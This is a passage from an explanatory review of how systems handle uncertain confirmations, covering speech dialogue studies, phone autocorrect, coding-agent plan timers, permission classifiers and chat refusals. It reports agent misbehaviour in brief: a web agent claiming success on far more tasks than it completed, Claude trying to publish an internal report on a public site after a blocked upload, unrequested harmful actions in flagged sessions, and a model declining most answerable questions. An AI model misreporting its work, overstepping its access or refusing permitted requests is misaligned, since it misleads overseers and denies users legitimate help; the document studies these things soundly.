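The deadline for objecting can be the user's next action rather than the end of a timer. In a telephone booking service, the easiest time to object is before the caller answers the next question, and on a phone keyboard it is before the writer presses the space bar. Researchers have studied both for decades, mostly by measuring completed tasks, time and uncorrected errors. Their results show what happens when people use a design, whereas Lin and colleagues' rankings show which design people would choose.

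### Explicit and implicit confirmation

In explicit confirmation, a speech system that may have misrecognised a city asks "Did you say Boston?" and waits. This works like No Default, because the booking goes no further until the caller answers. In implicit confirmation, the system says "To Boston. What day?" and keeps Boston if the caller only names a day. This is a form of Default Accept in which the caller's next reply takes the place of the response window.

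Suppose a caller wants to fly to Boston, but the recogniser returns "Austin". With explicit confirmation, the system asks "Did you say Austin?" and the caller replies "No, Boston". The system then asks "Did you say Boston?", and it asks for the day only after the caller says yes. With implicit confirmation, the system says "To Austin. What day?", the caller replies "No, Boston", and the system says "To Boston. What day?"

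The table counts each time the caller or the system speaks, from the caller's first mention of the city until the system has the right city and day. The last row assumes the system asks for the day again after a late correction.

| What happens | Turns with explicit confirmation | Turns with implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser gets the city right | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong city, and the caller replies "No, Boston" | 6 | 4 |
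| Wrong city, and the caller replies only "No" | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong city, and the caller objects only after hearing a flight to Austin | 10 | 6 |

An immediate "No, Boston" adds two turns in either design, and implicit confirmation is shorter in every row of the table. The argument for explicit confirmation therefore depends on how often callers object and whether the recogniser understands them when they do, neither of which the table shows.

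Corrections are harder for speech systems to recognise than ordinary replies. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, cite a study by Levow in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition but 44% after an error, probably because people exaggerate their pronunciation when they notice a problem. If every "No, Boston" had a 44% chance of failing, the caller would need 1.8 attempts on average, and recovery would take about 3.6 extra turns instead of two.

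### Success and speed on the telephone

In 1993, Danieli and Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian train timetable service in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*. One version used explicit confirmation, which required callers to answer "yes" or "no", and the other used implicit confirmation. The first trial had 20 participants who had never used a computerised telephone service, and the second had 15 staff from the laboratory that developed the service. All participants called both versions.

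| | New callers, explicit | New callers, implicit | Staff, explicit | Staff, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that gave the right information | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length of call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Share of turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

Calls with explicit confirmation succeeded more often but were much longer. The shares in the last row exaggerate the difference in repair work, because the implicit calls had fewer turns in total. New callers and the system together spent about three turns per call on corrections with implicit confirmation and two with explicit confirmation.

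If callers kept ringing back until they succeeded, with the same chance of success each time, new callers would spend about 6 minutes 46 seconds per success with explicit confirmation and 6 minutes 32 seconds with implicit. Staff would spend 5 minutes 20 seconds with explicit and 3 minutes 35 seconds with implicit. On time alone, the implicit version could still be the better choice for experienced users. But this assumes that callers know when a call has failed, and someone given a timetable for the wrong station may not notice the mistake until they try to travel.

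The two versions also differed in other ways. The explicit one offered information about train services, which lengthened its calls. The implicit one gave up after three requests for repetition and referred the caller to a human operator, which probably lowered its success rate. So we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference in call length or success rate came from confirmation.

By contrast, explicit confirmation added no turns compared with implicit confirmation in a Dutch service developed in ARISE, a European project to automate train enquiries. *Evaluation of the Dutch train timetable information system developed in the ARISE project* (Sanderman, Sturm and colleagues, 1998) reports the test of explicit confirmation, with 68 people calling from home and ten in a laboratory. It may have added no turns because a single explicit question can cover several details, whereas the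 Italian service checked the stations one at a time after an error. Explicit questions may also have avoided some later corrections.

These comparisons provide little evidence about satisfaction. Danieli and Gerbino had callers complete a questionnaire but compared the two versions on performance alone. They left it to later research to determine how to measure friendliness from the user's point of view.

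### Why callers let errors through

An implicit question is awkward to correct because the caller has to reject an assumption in the question while deciding whether to answer it. Krahmer and colleagues studied this in 120 calls to two Dutch timetable systems. When a question contained an error, callers used an average of 3.4 words to reply if it was explicit and 7.1 if it was implicit. The share of spoken replies that included "no" or something similar was 57% for the explicit questions and 15% for the implicit ones. After the implicit questions, most callers corrected the detail directly, which gave the recogniser a longer sentence to process and no simple signal that something was wrong.

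In one of these calls, a caller travelling from Eindhoven to Reuver had to name Reuver five times. The system replaced it with Winsum, then Utrecht, then Zutphen. When it asked an explicit question and the caller said no, it discarded everything it had collected and started again. Another caller wanted to travel on Christmas Day, but the system asked what time they wanted to leave on July 12. The caller was silent, so the system repeated the question with the same wrong date.

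The analysis included only 29 wrong implicit questions, so its percentages are rough. Krahmer and colleagues also excluded calls in which people accepted a wrong result, so the figures describe how callers object but not how often. *Confirmation strategies to improve correction rates in a telephonic inquiry dialogue system* (Lavelle, de Calmés and Pérennou, 1999) found that callers to a French system seldom refuted implicit questions.

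*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) gives the numbers needed to calculate a timely correction rate. The data came from RoomLine, a spoken system for booking meeting rooms. Besides explicit and implicit confirmations, Bohus counted prompts that happened to mention an earlier detail, such as the date, while asking about something else.

| | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation | Detail mentioned in passing |
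|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details presented to the user | 279 | 229 | 457 |
| Corrected in the next reply | 250 (90%) | 111 (48%) | 138 (30%) |
| Chance that a detail was right if the user didn't correct it | 98% | 82% | 89% |

The last row applies the earlier formula for interpreting silence. After an implicit confirmation, users left 552 right details and 118 wrong ones uncorrected, so an uncorrected detail had an 82% chance of being right. RoomLine's rule raised its confidence to 95% unless it detected an objection or a new value. That was too high after implicit confirmations, even before counting the objections the recogniser missed.

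Users included a "no" or similar word in 72% of their replies to wrong explicit questions, but the recogniser's versions of those replies contained one only 61% of the time. False accepts can therefore happen even with No Default.

Many of the uncorrected errors did no harm. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that a user needed a whiteboard, the user could ignore the mistake and still book a suitable room. Users let 118 wrong details pass after an implicit confirmation. They corrected 49 of these later, including 47 that mattered to the booking. Of the 69 they never corrected, 14 mattered and 55 did not. With a timely correction rate of 48%, 14 lasting errors therefore contributed to failed bookings, and the late corrections also took time.

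The test may affect how many errors people correct. Sturm, den Os and Boves (1999), in *Issues in spoken dialogue systems*, point out that it is hard to infer users' real intentions and that set scenarios are a poor solution. A test user following a scenario has no train to catch, so may let an error pass that a real traveller would correct.

### Choosing a confirmation from confidence

A speech system can use both types of confirmation. RoomLine normally accepted a detail without confirmation if its confidence was above 0.8, used implicit confirmation between 0.5 and 0.8, asked explicitly between 0.3 and 0.5, and discarded the detail below 0.3. These ranges follow the same idea as Horvitz's thresholds, with implicit confirmation between asking and acting as a kind of question that takes the user less effort.

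The scores seem to have been a poor guide. RoomLine was wrong about 29% of the details it confirmed implicitly and 19% of those it confirmed explicitly, although the thresholds should have sent the more doubtful ones to explicit confirmation. This may be partly because some kinds of information were never confirmed implicitly. Bohus also had the system choose at random a fifth of the time to collect data on each option.

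Choosing between the two types by confidence seems to have worked on the Dutch train service. Sturm, den Os and Boves (1999), in *Dialogue management in the dutch ARISE train timetable information system*, tested the mixture with 25 experts and more than 200 anonymous calls. Dialogues became shorter, and success rates rose slightly. The new version also told callers what they could ask and handled exceptions differently, so these changes may explain some of the improvement.

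The thresholds in RoomLine were simple cut-offs. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, derives thresholds from recorded dialogues, using how long each kind of confirmation takes and the consequences of failing at the task. This is one way to find utilities for Horvitz's equations, at least for losses that appear in a recording.

Callers' reactions provide information that the original confidence score lacks. Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when the caller's reply suggests a problem. In their data, a program correctly identified whether the system's question contained an error in 97% of cases, while always guessing that it didn't would have been right in 68%. The program used features that people had labelled by hand, such as whether the caller corrected a detail. A later version that used only information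 available to a working system reached 90%.

Bohus trained a model to revise the system's confidence after each reply, instead of using rules such as the automatic rise to 95%. *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces* reports a user study in which this made conversations more successful and more efficient across a wide range of recognition error rates. A headset could use the same method when a user stays silent. It would learn from past prompts how often silence had meant agreement, so it would need a way to find out afterwards whether the user wanted the photo.

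### Autocorrect and the suggestion bar

Phone keyboards often combine two defaults. Autocorrect replaces a word it classifies as misspelled unless the writer intervenes, usually by choosing the original spelling before pressing space or undoing the change afterwards. A suggestion bar changes nothing until the writer taps a word. The writer can dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type, without pressing a reject button. This is similar to Default Reject, but with no countdown.

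*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) measured both autocorrect and suggestions. The researchers recruited 170 people online and analysed the typing of 150, who each copied 30 short phrases on their own Android phones. The researchers supplied the autocorrect and suggestion software so they could record every change and compare it with the intended text.

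Autocorrect changed about 3% of the words, and 7% of its changes were wrong. Many of the wrong changes involved names, such as Dowd and Omaha. Repairing a wrong change took 5.5 seconds on average, but the time varied greatly. Writers undid 30% of the wrong changes immediately and left 36% in the text because they either didn't notice them or didn't bother to fix them.

In 52% of autocorrect's wrong changes, what the person had typed was closer to the intended word than the replacement was, so undo would restore a better word only about half the time. In one of the other cases, autocorrect changed "ma" to "man" when the writer wanted "am". Undoing that change would bring back "ma", which the writer would still have to fix.

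By these figures, seven of every 100 autocorrect changes are wrong, and writers repair about 4.5 of them, which takes 25 seconds in total. Autocorrect therefore saves time overall if the other 93 changes save more than about 0.27 seconds each, and fixing a typing mistake by hand will nearly always take longer than that. The estimate leaves out the 2.5 wrong words that stay in the text, any of which could do more harm than the lost time if it changes the meaning of a message.

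Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without an autocorrection (p = 0.61). They report a test statistic of 5.15, which would imply a far smaller p-value, but 0.515 would match, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Autocorrect usually acts after a typing mistake, and phrases in which people corrected errors themselves were significantly slower. If the p-value is right, autocorrect could therefore have saved most of the time that people would otherwise have lost to those mistakes.

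Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that autocorrection directly affected people's frustration and how mentally and physically demanding typing felt. A writer may remember one ridiculous replacement for longer than dozens of corrections that worked, and average typing speed would not reflect this.

### When the preferred keyboard is slower

People went back to edit only 48 of the 2,956 words (1.6%) they picked from the suggestion bar, although each edit took about eight seconds. However, picking a word took an average of 7.1 seconds from start to finish, compared with 5.0 seconds per word overall. Alharbi and colleagues conclude that suggestions slow people down.

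People used suggestions for longer words, so the two-second difference doesn't show that picking a word was slower than typing the same word. The words they picked averaged seven letters, while words in the phrase collection averaged about four. If typing time rose in proportion to length, a seven-letter word would take about 8.6 seconds to type by hand, longer than picking it. The true figure may be lower, because some of the time spent on each word probably doesn't depend on its length.

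*A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, the keyboard experiment described earlier, provides better evidence because it controlled how readily suggestions appeared instead of comparing words that people had chosen to enter in different ways. People preferred frequent suggestions even though these slowed them down, so a designer who relied on a preference survey would have picked the slower keyboard.

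*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry Design* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites evidence that helps explain the lost time. Selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke, and typists check the list more often than they choose from it. In Alharbi and colleagues' data, each pick saved about five characters. If a pick takes as long as three keystrokes, the gain is about two keystrokes, which a few unsuccessful glances at the list could cancel out.

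People may have good reasons to accept a slower keyboard, since a suggestion can confirm a difficult spelling or make typing feel like less work. But their ratings don't reflect errors they never noticed, such as a change to a colleague's name. A writer who spots the change before sending can fix it with a few keystrokes, but fixing it afterwards may take a second message and an apology.

### How far the old results still apply

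The error rates in these telephone studies are out of date. In Danieli and Gerbino's trials, the Italian service understood only 51% of sentences from new callers and 59% from staff. The 2020 keyboard software was also deliberately designed to resemble slightly outdated Android versions. Current speech recognisers and language models make far fewer such mistakes, so the old success rates are a poor guide to how a new assistant will perform.

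Explicit confirmation is less useful when the system makes fewer errors. In RoomLine, people failed to correct 52% of wrong details after an implicit confirmation and 10% after an explicit one. When 29% of details are wrong, replacing implicit with explicit confirmation prevents one uncorrected error for about every eight questions. If only 2% are wrong and people correct errors at the same rates, preventing one takes about 120 questions, or 240 extra turns in the worked example. That would be tiresome for a train enquiry but might be reasonable before a large bank transfer. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of speech applications, advises implicit confirmation when confidence is high, but warns that users may not notice an error or may be reluctant to correct it.

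The correction rates may change, though, because habituation could make people less attentive as errors become rarer. Li and Feit found a related effect in a computer model of a typist that learns when to look at suggestions and when to keep typing. When suggestions were more accurate, the model used them more, but it also relied on them too much and failed more often. The best balance came at an accuracy of 60% to 70%.

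That doesn't mean designers should make their suggestions worse. Li and Feit built a personal tendency to rely on suggestions into their model, so the overreliance in its results partly depends on how they represented that tendency. The model can reproduce many habits of human typists, but people might learn to check the words that matter most, as RoomLine's users did with their bookings. An experiment could give people suggestions of different accuracy for several weeks and count the wrong words in the messages they send.

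## How do AI agents and chat assistants handle uncertain requests?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It can spend half an hour working from one misreading of a request, whereas an uncorrected autocorrection usually affects one word. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday hasn't said which airport to use, what time of day to fly or whether they want a return ticket. The agent can stop and ask (a version of No Default), state its guess and carry on unless the user corrects it (a version of Default Accept), or leave the booking undone until it hears more (a version of Default Reject).

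Even when a request is clear, an agent may be uncertain whether it is allowed to delete a folder to complete it, and a chat assistant may be uncertain whether its answer is true. Only the user can say which flight they prefer, but a second program can often check whether a command is dangerous. The user usually can't settle a factual question, because they don't know the answer either.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that an agent can fill many gaps in a request by looking up the missing information, but others concern preferences or intentions that only the user can clarify. An agent loses most of its usefulness if it stops to ask about every gap, but it will sometimes do the wrong task if it never asks.

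### What coding agents do when nobody replies

Coding agents, which write and run software, use timers much like those in Lin and colleagues' prototypes. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, its agent Devin presents a plan, waits 30 seconds for feedback and then goes ahead. Users can change this setting or click "Wait for my approval". Google's agent Jules also presents a plan first, and a timer eventually approves it if the user navigates away. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says users don't need to "babysit".

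The documentation for Gamecraft, a smaller coding agent, describes an optional timer on the agent's questions. If the timer is on and the user doesn't reply, the agent takes the first of its own suggested answers after 60 seconds, or after a wait the user has set between 1 and 300 seconds. This design combines a list of interpretations with Default Accept.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It has since moved to an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones.

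| Product and setting | What the user can answer | If the user stays silent | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual approval | Each file change or command | The action waits | No Default |
| Devin, "Wait for my approval" | The plan | The plan waits | No Default |
| Devin, standard setting | The plan | Work starts after 30 seconds | Default Accept |
| Jules, when the user has left | The plan | Work starts when a timer ends | Default Accept |
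| Gamecraft, automatic answers | A question from the agent | The agent uses its first suggestion | Default Accept |
| Claude Code, auto mode | An action the classifier has blocked | The action doesn't go ahead, though the agent may try another route | Default Reject, without a timer |

None of the timers in the table defaults to reject when the user doesn't respond. This makes sense for a plan, since a user who has just set a task presumably wants some version of it done. But people give work to an agent so they can do something else, and a user who has switched to another window may not see a 30-second countdown.

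A wrongly approved plan in Jules may do little harm beyond lost time, because Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine. Gamecraft's timer seems riskier, because it applies when the agent is unsure enough to ask.

Google has since added a check for plans that nobody reads. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and revises these plans before Jules runs any code. It reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. The second agent can spot a plan that won't work, but it has no more information than the first about what the user wanted. Google's *Interactive Plan* (2025) describes a mode that addresses this, in which Jules reads the code and asks the user clarifying questions before it settles on a plan.

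Telling the user about an assumption may not be enough. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with incomplete instructions, marks an agent as falsely confident if it states an assumption without asking the user to confirm it. An agent that mentions its guess in the middle of a long progress report would fail this test, even though the user could have read it and objected.

### Finding the points where a user has a choice

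An agent can ask about a choice only if it recognises there is one. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who can't glance at the screen to see which options an agent has passed over.

The researchers first had four people use an existing web agent for a week. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out. It reported success on 484 of them but had done only 189 correctly. It had made a mistake on 113, and the remaining 182 were open to interpretation. Of these 182, 107 left out something the task needed, such as a travel date, and 75 had several equally good answers, from which the agent picked one. Interviews showed that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants hadn't realised there was a choice. Default Accept would not have helped in these cases, because the participants had no reason to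 object.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, looks for such choices at every step. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on a shopping site:

1. Morae first carries out the actions that would reveal a choice, such as searching for the drink and sorting the results by price.
2. Its language model writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products match the request, and answers them itself. The possible answers are "yes", "no", "unanswerable" and "not important". Only a "yes" counts as an ambiguity.
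3. If there is an ambiguity, Morae checks whether it has gathered enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If three drinks share the lowest price, it may still need to collect their flavours and ratings.
4. Once it has the details, it pauses and displays the options as buttons or form fields that work with a screen reader.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They compared Morae with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, and with a simpler agent instructed to pause when a preference seemed unclear. A pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step.

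| | Morae | Operator | Simple instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% | 18.0% |
| Success on tasks that required no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% | 33.1% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% | 25.5% |
| Share of required pauses it made | 69.8% | 59.1% | 18.6% |
| Share of its pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% | 60.0% |

Telling a model to ask when unsure did very little. Morae found many more of the choices, but did worse than Operator when there was nothing to ask about. By these figures, Morae's overall lead holds only if at least 42% of tasks require a pause. In the field study, Peng and colleagues found ambiguity in 32% of feasible requests, though some tasks that failed for other reasons may also have been ambiguous.

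The scoring also counts a needless pause to ask a question as a complete failure, just like buying the wrong drink, even though the pause might take the user only a few seconds. Weighting the two errors by their harm, as Horvitz does, would therefore favour Morae.

In the user study, ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on Target's shopping site, Google Calendar and Google Docs. Peng and colleagues had built Morae on TaxyAI, an open-source agent.

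| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Time in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. The time per success was 23.5 for Morae, 22.2 for Operator and 21.4 for TaxyAI, so Morae's extra time brought a nearly proportional number of extra successes.

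The pauses may not fully explain Morae's better results. Morae also played a sound for each action and confirmed each result, while Operator ran in a remote browser that participants' screen readers couldn't read. One participant said they would be comfortable with fewer pauses but expected others to want more, and suggested letting each user choose. The agents date from early 2025, so current ones would probably complete more of the tasks, but even a more capable agent can't determine which flavour a user likes if the user has never told it.

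### How often should an agent check its work with the user?

An agent can make a mistake partway through a task even when the request is clear. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When the result was wrong, participants usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

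Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time from the last verified step, *i*, if the next check comes after step *j*:

time = check + P(no error) × (best time from *j*) + the sum, over each step *m* where the first error could be, of P(*m*) × (find it + explain it + redo steps *m* to *j* + best time from *m* − 1)

A program finds the checkpoints that minimize expected time by working backwards from the end of the task. The table below applies the formula to an invented task with two steps. Checking the result and inspecting a step for an error each take one unit of time. The table leaves out the time spent explaining a correction because it doesn't affect where the best checkpoints are.

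| Chance that each step is right | Time to redo one step | Expected time, checking after each step | Expected time, checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Checking only at the end is best if the agent is reliable and quick. Frequent checks are worthwhile if the agent makes more mistakes or takes a long time to redo its work. As agents improve, they need fewer checks per step, but they also take on longer tasks, where an early error can waste more work.

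In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that made mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The checkpoints would help less with an agent that rarely made mistakes.

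The formula assumes that a user who checks a step will notice if it is wrong. In the earlier study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, for example because the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In such cases, the agent needs to ask about the user's preference before it books.

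### How late is too late to ask?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. The researchers took 84 tasks with information missing from the instructions and supplied it at different points, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They did more than 6,000 runs across four language models.

The table gives results for tasks that involve using software tools. Each figure is the estimated probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

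| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. If an agent spends 30 actions on a report by calendar quarter and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, much of that work is useless. Information about inputs kept some value until about halfway, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring. Agents that received it near the end did worse than agents that never received it.

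Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking about anything after the halfway point is worse than not asking, but their results include an exception. When a coding task was missing a constraint, such as a rule the solution had to follow, agents that learned it 90% of the way through still had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned it. Some groups had as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact cut-off points are uncertain.

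These results support asking about the goal before work starts, which is when Devin and Jules present their plans. They also limit when an agent should follow the advice from the model by Wang and colleagues, which is to continue with other work while waiting for an answer. That is reasonable if the question is about a data source, but if it is about the goal, the agent may be working on the wrong thing.

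In another 300 sessions, the agents could decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may no longer hold. Every task was missing some information, though an agent could complete some tasks without it, so a few of the questions may have been unnecessary. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but the late timing of its questions seems a clearer fault than their number.

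### Approving actions one by one

The evidence against constant questions is stronger when the agent is asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they want, while a shell command may be hard to read and is nearly always harmless.

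A high approval rate could mean that the commands were fine. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary approval request with one for an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, the habituation one would expect from frequent prompts.

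The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Every dangerous command that testers approved was a false accept under No Default.

Anthropic was testing its own product in this experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The experiment also included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks a safe one.

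Its data from real use show a difference in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking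 the user for approval each time.

Many users had already stopped answering individual requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. A summary of that study on jc-aiwiki reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to managing by exception, though no prompt told them when to look.

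Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar design. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. The classifier sends its reasons to the agent, which often finds a safer method without involving the user. It also checks whether the user's request justifies the action, so the same command can be allowed in one task and blocked in another. Gomes and McPeak give no figure for dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

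A classifier of this kind can't replace Morae's questions. Adding the wrong flavour of sparkling water to a basket is permitted and reversible, and it doesn't damage any files, so there is no reason for a permission check to stop it.

### When a chat assistant declines to answer

A chat assistant that doubts its answer can give it anyway or decline. Declining is a false reject if the answer would have been right, while giving a wrong answer is closer to a false accept. A model that rarely invents facts may be declining too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered.

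Nahar and colleagues studied how people react to both outcomes. They had 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with an assistant's replies, which were correct answers, hallucinations (plausible but false answers) or refusals. Of the five groups, one saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. In each of these pairs, one group was told only that the assistant was unable to answer, and the other was also given a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

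Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. Hallucinations scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals, even though participants rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers.

| Average satisfaction with refusals | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
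| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Repetition may also have contributed to this difference, because people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, while those who saw two read each reason once, and a stock phrase sounds less like an explanation the second time.

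People rated hallucinations about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with about 3.9 for correct answers, so they were unsure about the hallucinations but didn't regard them as false. The ratings therefore don't show that people prefer an answer they know is wrong to no answer. The raters were also judging replies to questions they hadn't asked, and the answers had no consequences for them. Someone who had acted on a false answer about medication would presumably rate it lower afterwards.

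Ratings of the assistant as a whole didn't differ significantly between the five groups, although people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the version without refusals higher. Refusals also didn't make the assistant's other answers seem more reliable. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on user ratings could end up rewarding guesses, because users find a guess more satisfying than a refusal even when refusing is the better response.

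### Withholding a doubtful suggestion

Declining looks better when the user can decide without help. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked people to decide whether short phrases came from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the right label for all twenty clear phrases. For the ten ambiguous phrases, such as one saying only that quality mattered more than brand, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third none.

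Without suggestions, the 108 people whose answers counted labelled the ambiguous phrases correctly 69% of the time. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, to 42%, while correct ones raised it by only seven, to 76%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

If these effects hold for a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, a suggestion has to be right at least 79% of the time (27 divided by 34) to be better than no suggestion. Few systems will be that accurate on their hardest cases. People also judged the effect poorly, as more than half of those who received wrong suggestions said the software hadn't influenced them.

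All three groups rated the software's performance, competence and trustworthiness similarly. As in the chat study, declining didn't clearly lower people's opinion of the system. Participants in the group without suggestions had learned in advance that the software sometimes couldn't reach a decision, which may have helped, as preparation did with the scheduling assistant. They could also read the phrase and decide for themselves, whereas someone whose question a chat assistant refuses still has no answer.

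### Who receives the uncertain decisions?

Averages like these can hide differences between groups of people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers software that advises a human decision-maker, such as a bank employee who approves loans. Under selective abstention, the employee doesn't see predictions whose confidence is below a threshold.

Sargeant and colleagues object that a model is usually less certain about groups that appear rarely in its training data or whose records are incomplete, so a single threshold withholds more predictions about them. If the model is uncertain about 5% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, people in the second group are four times as likely to have their case decided without it. They may face delays, extra scrutiny and the prejudices of whoever reviews the application. Sargeant and colleagues also cite research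 in which abstention widened gaps in accuracy between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for those already worst served.

The same problem can arise in content moderation. If a model has learned little about a minority community's language, it will send that community's posts to human moderators more often, and the results may be less consistent.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, in which the employee still sees an uncertain prediction, but with a low-confidence warning that gives them a reason to slow down. Even so, they argue that both methods could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because a neutral rule can be indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

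Their case rests on legal analysis and earlier studies, not on an experiment with decision-makers. The laptop and jacket results are a reason for caution, because people followed wrong suggestions and did worse than they would have without them. But those suggestions carried no warning, and neither paper tests whether a warning would have made people resist them. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to interpret confidence scores.

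The argument applies to questions as well as predictions. If a voice assistant recognises some accents less well, a single confidence threshold will make it ask those speakers questions more often. Under Default Reject, it would also drop more of their requests, because it drops a request when the speaker misses the prompt.

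## How can a designer work out and test which default costs least?

To choose a default, a designer needs to know how often users want the action, how much harm each error does and how many people answer in time. A simple cost model can combine these. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration and extends Horvitz's rule to include people who don't answer.

### A cost model for the three designs

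The model has seven inputs:

- *p* is the probability that the user wants the action.
- *a* is the cost of a false accept.
- *b* is the cost of a false reject.
- *e* is the effort of answering the prompt.
- *d* is the cost of waiting for an answer.
- *u* is the chance that a user rejects an unwanted action in time.
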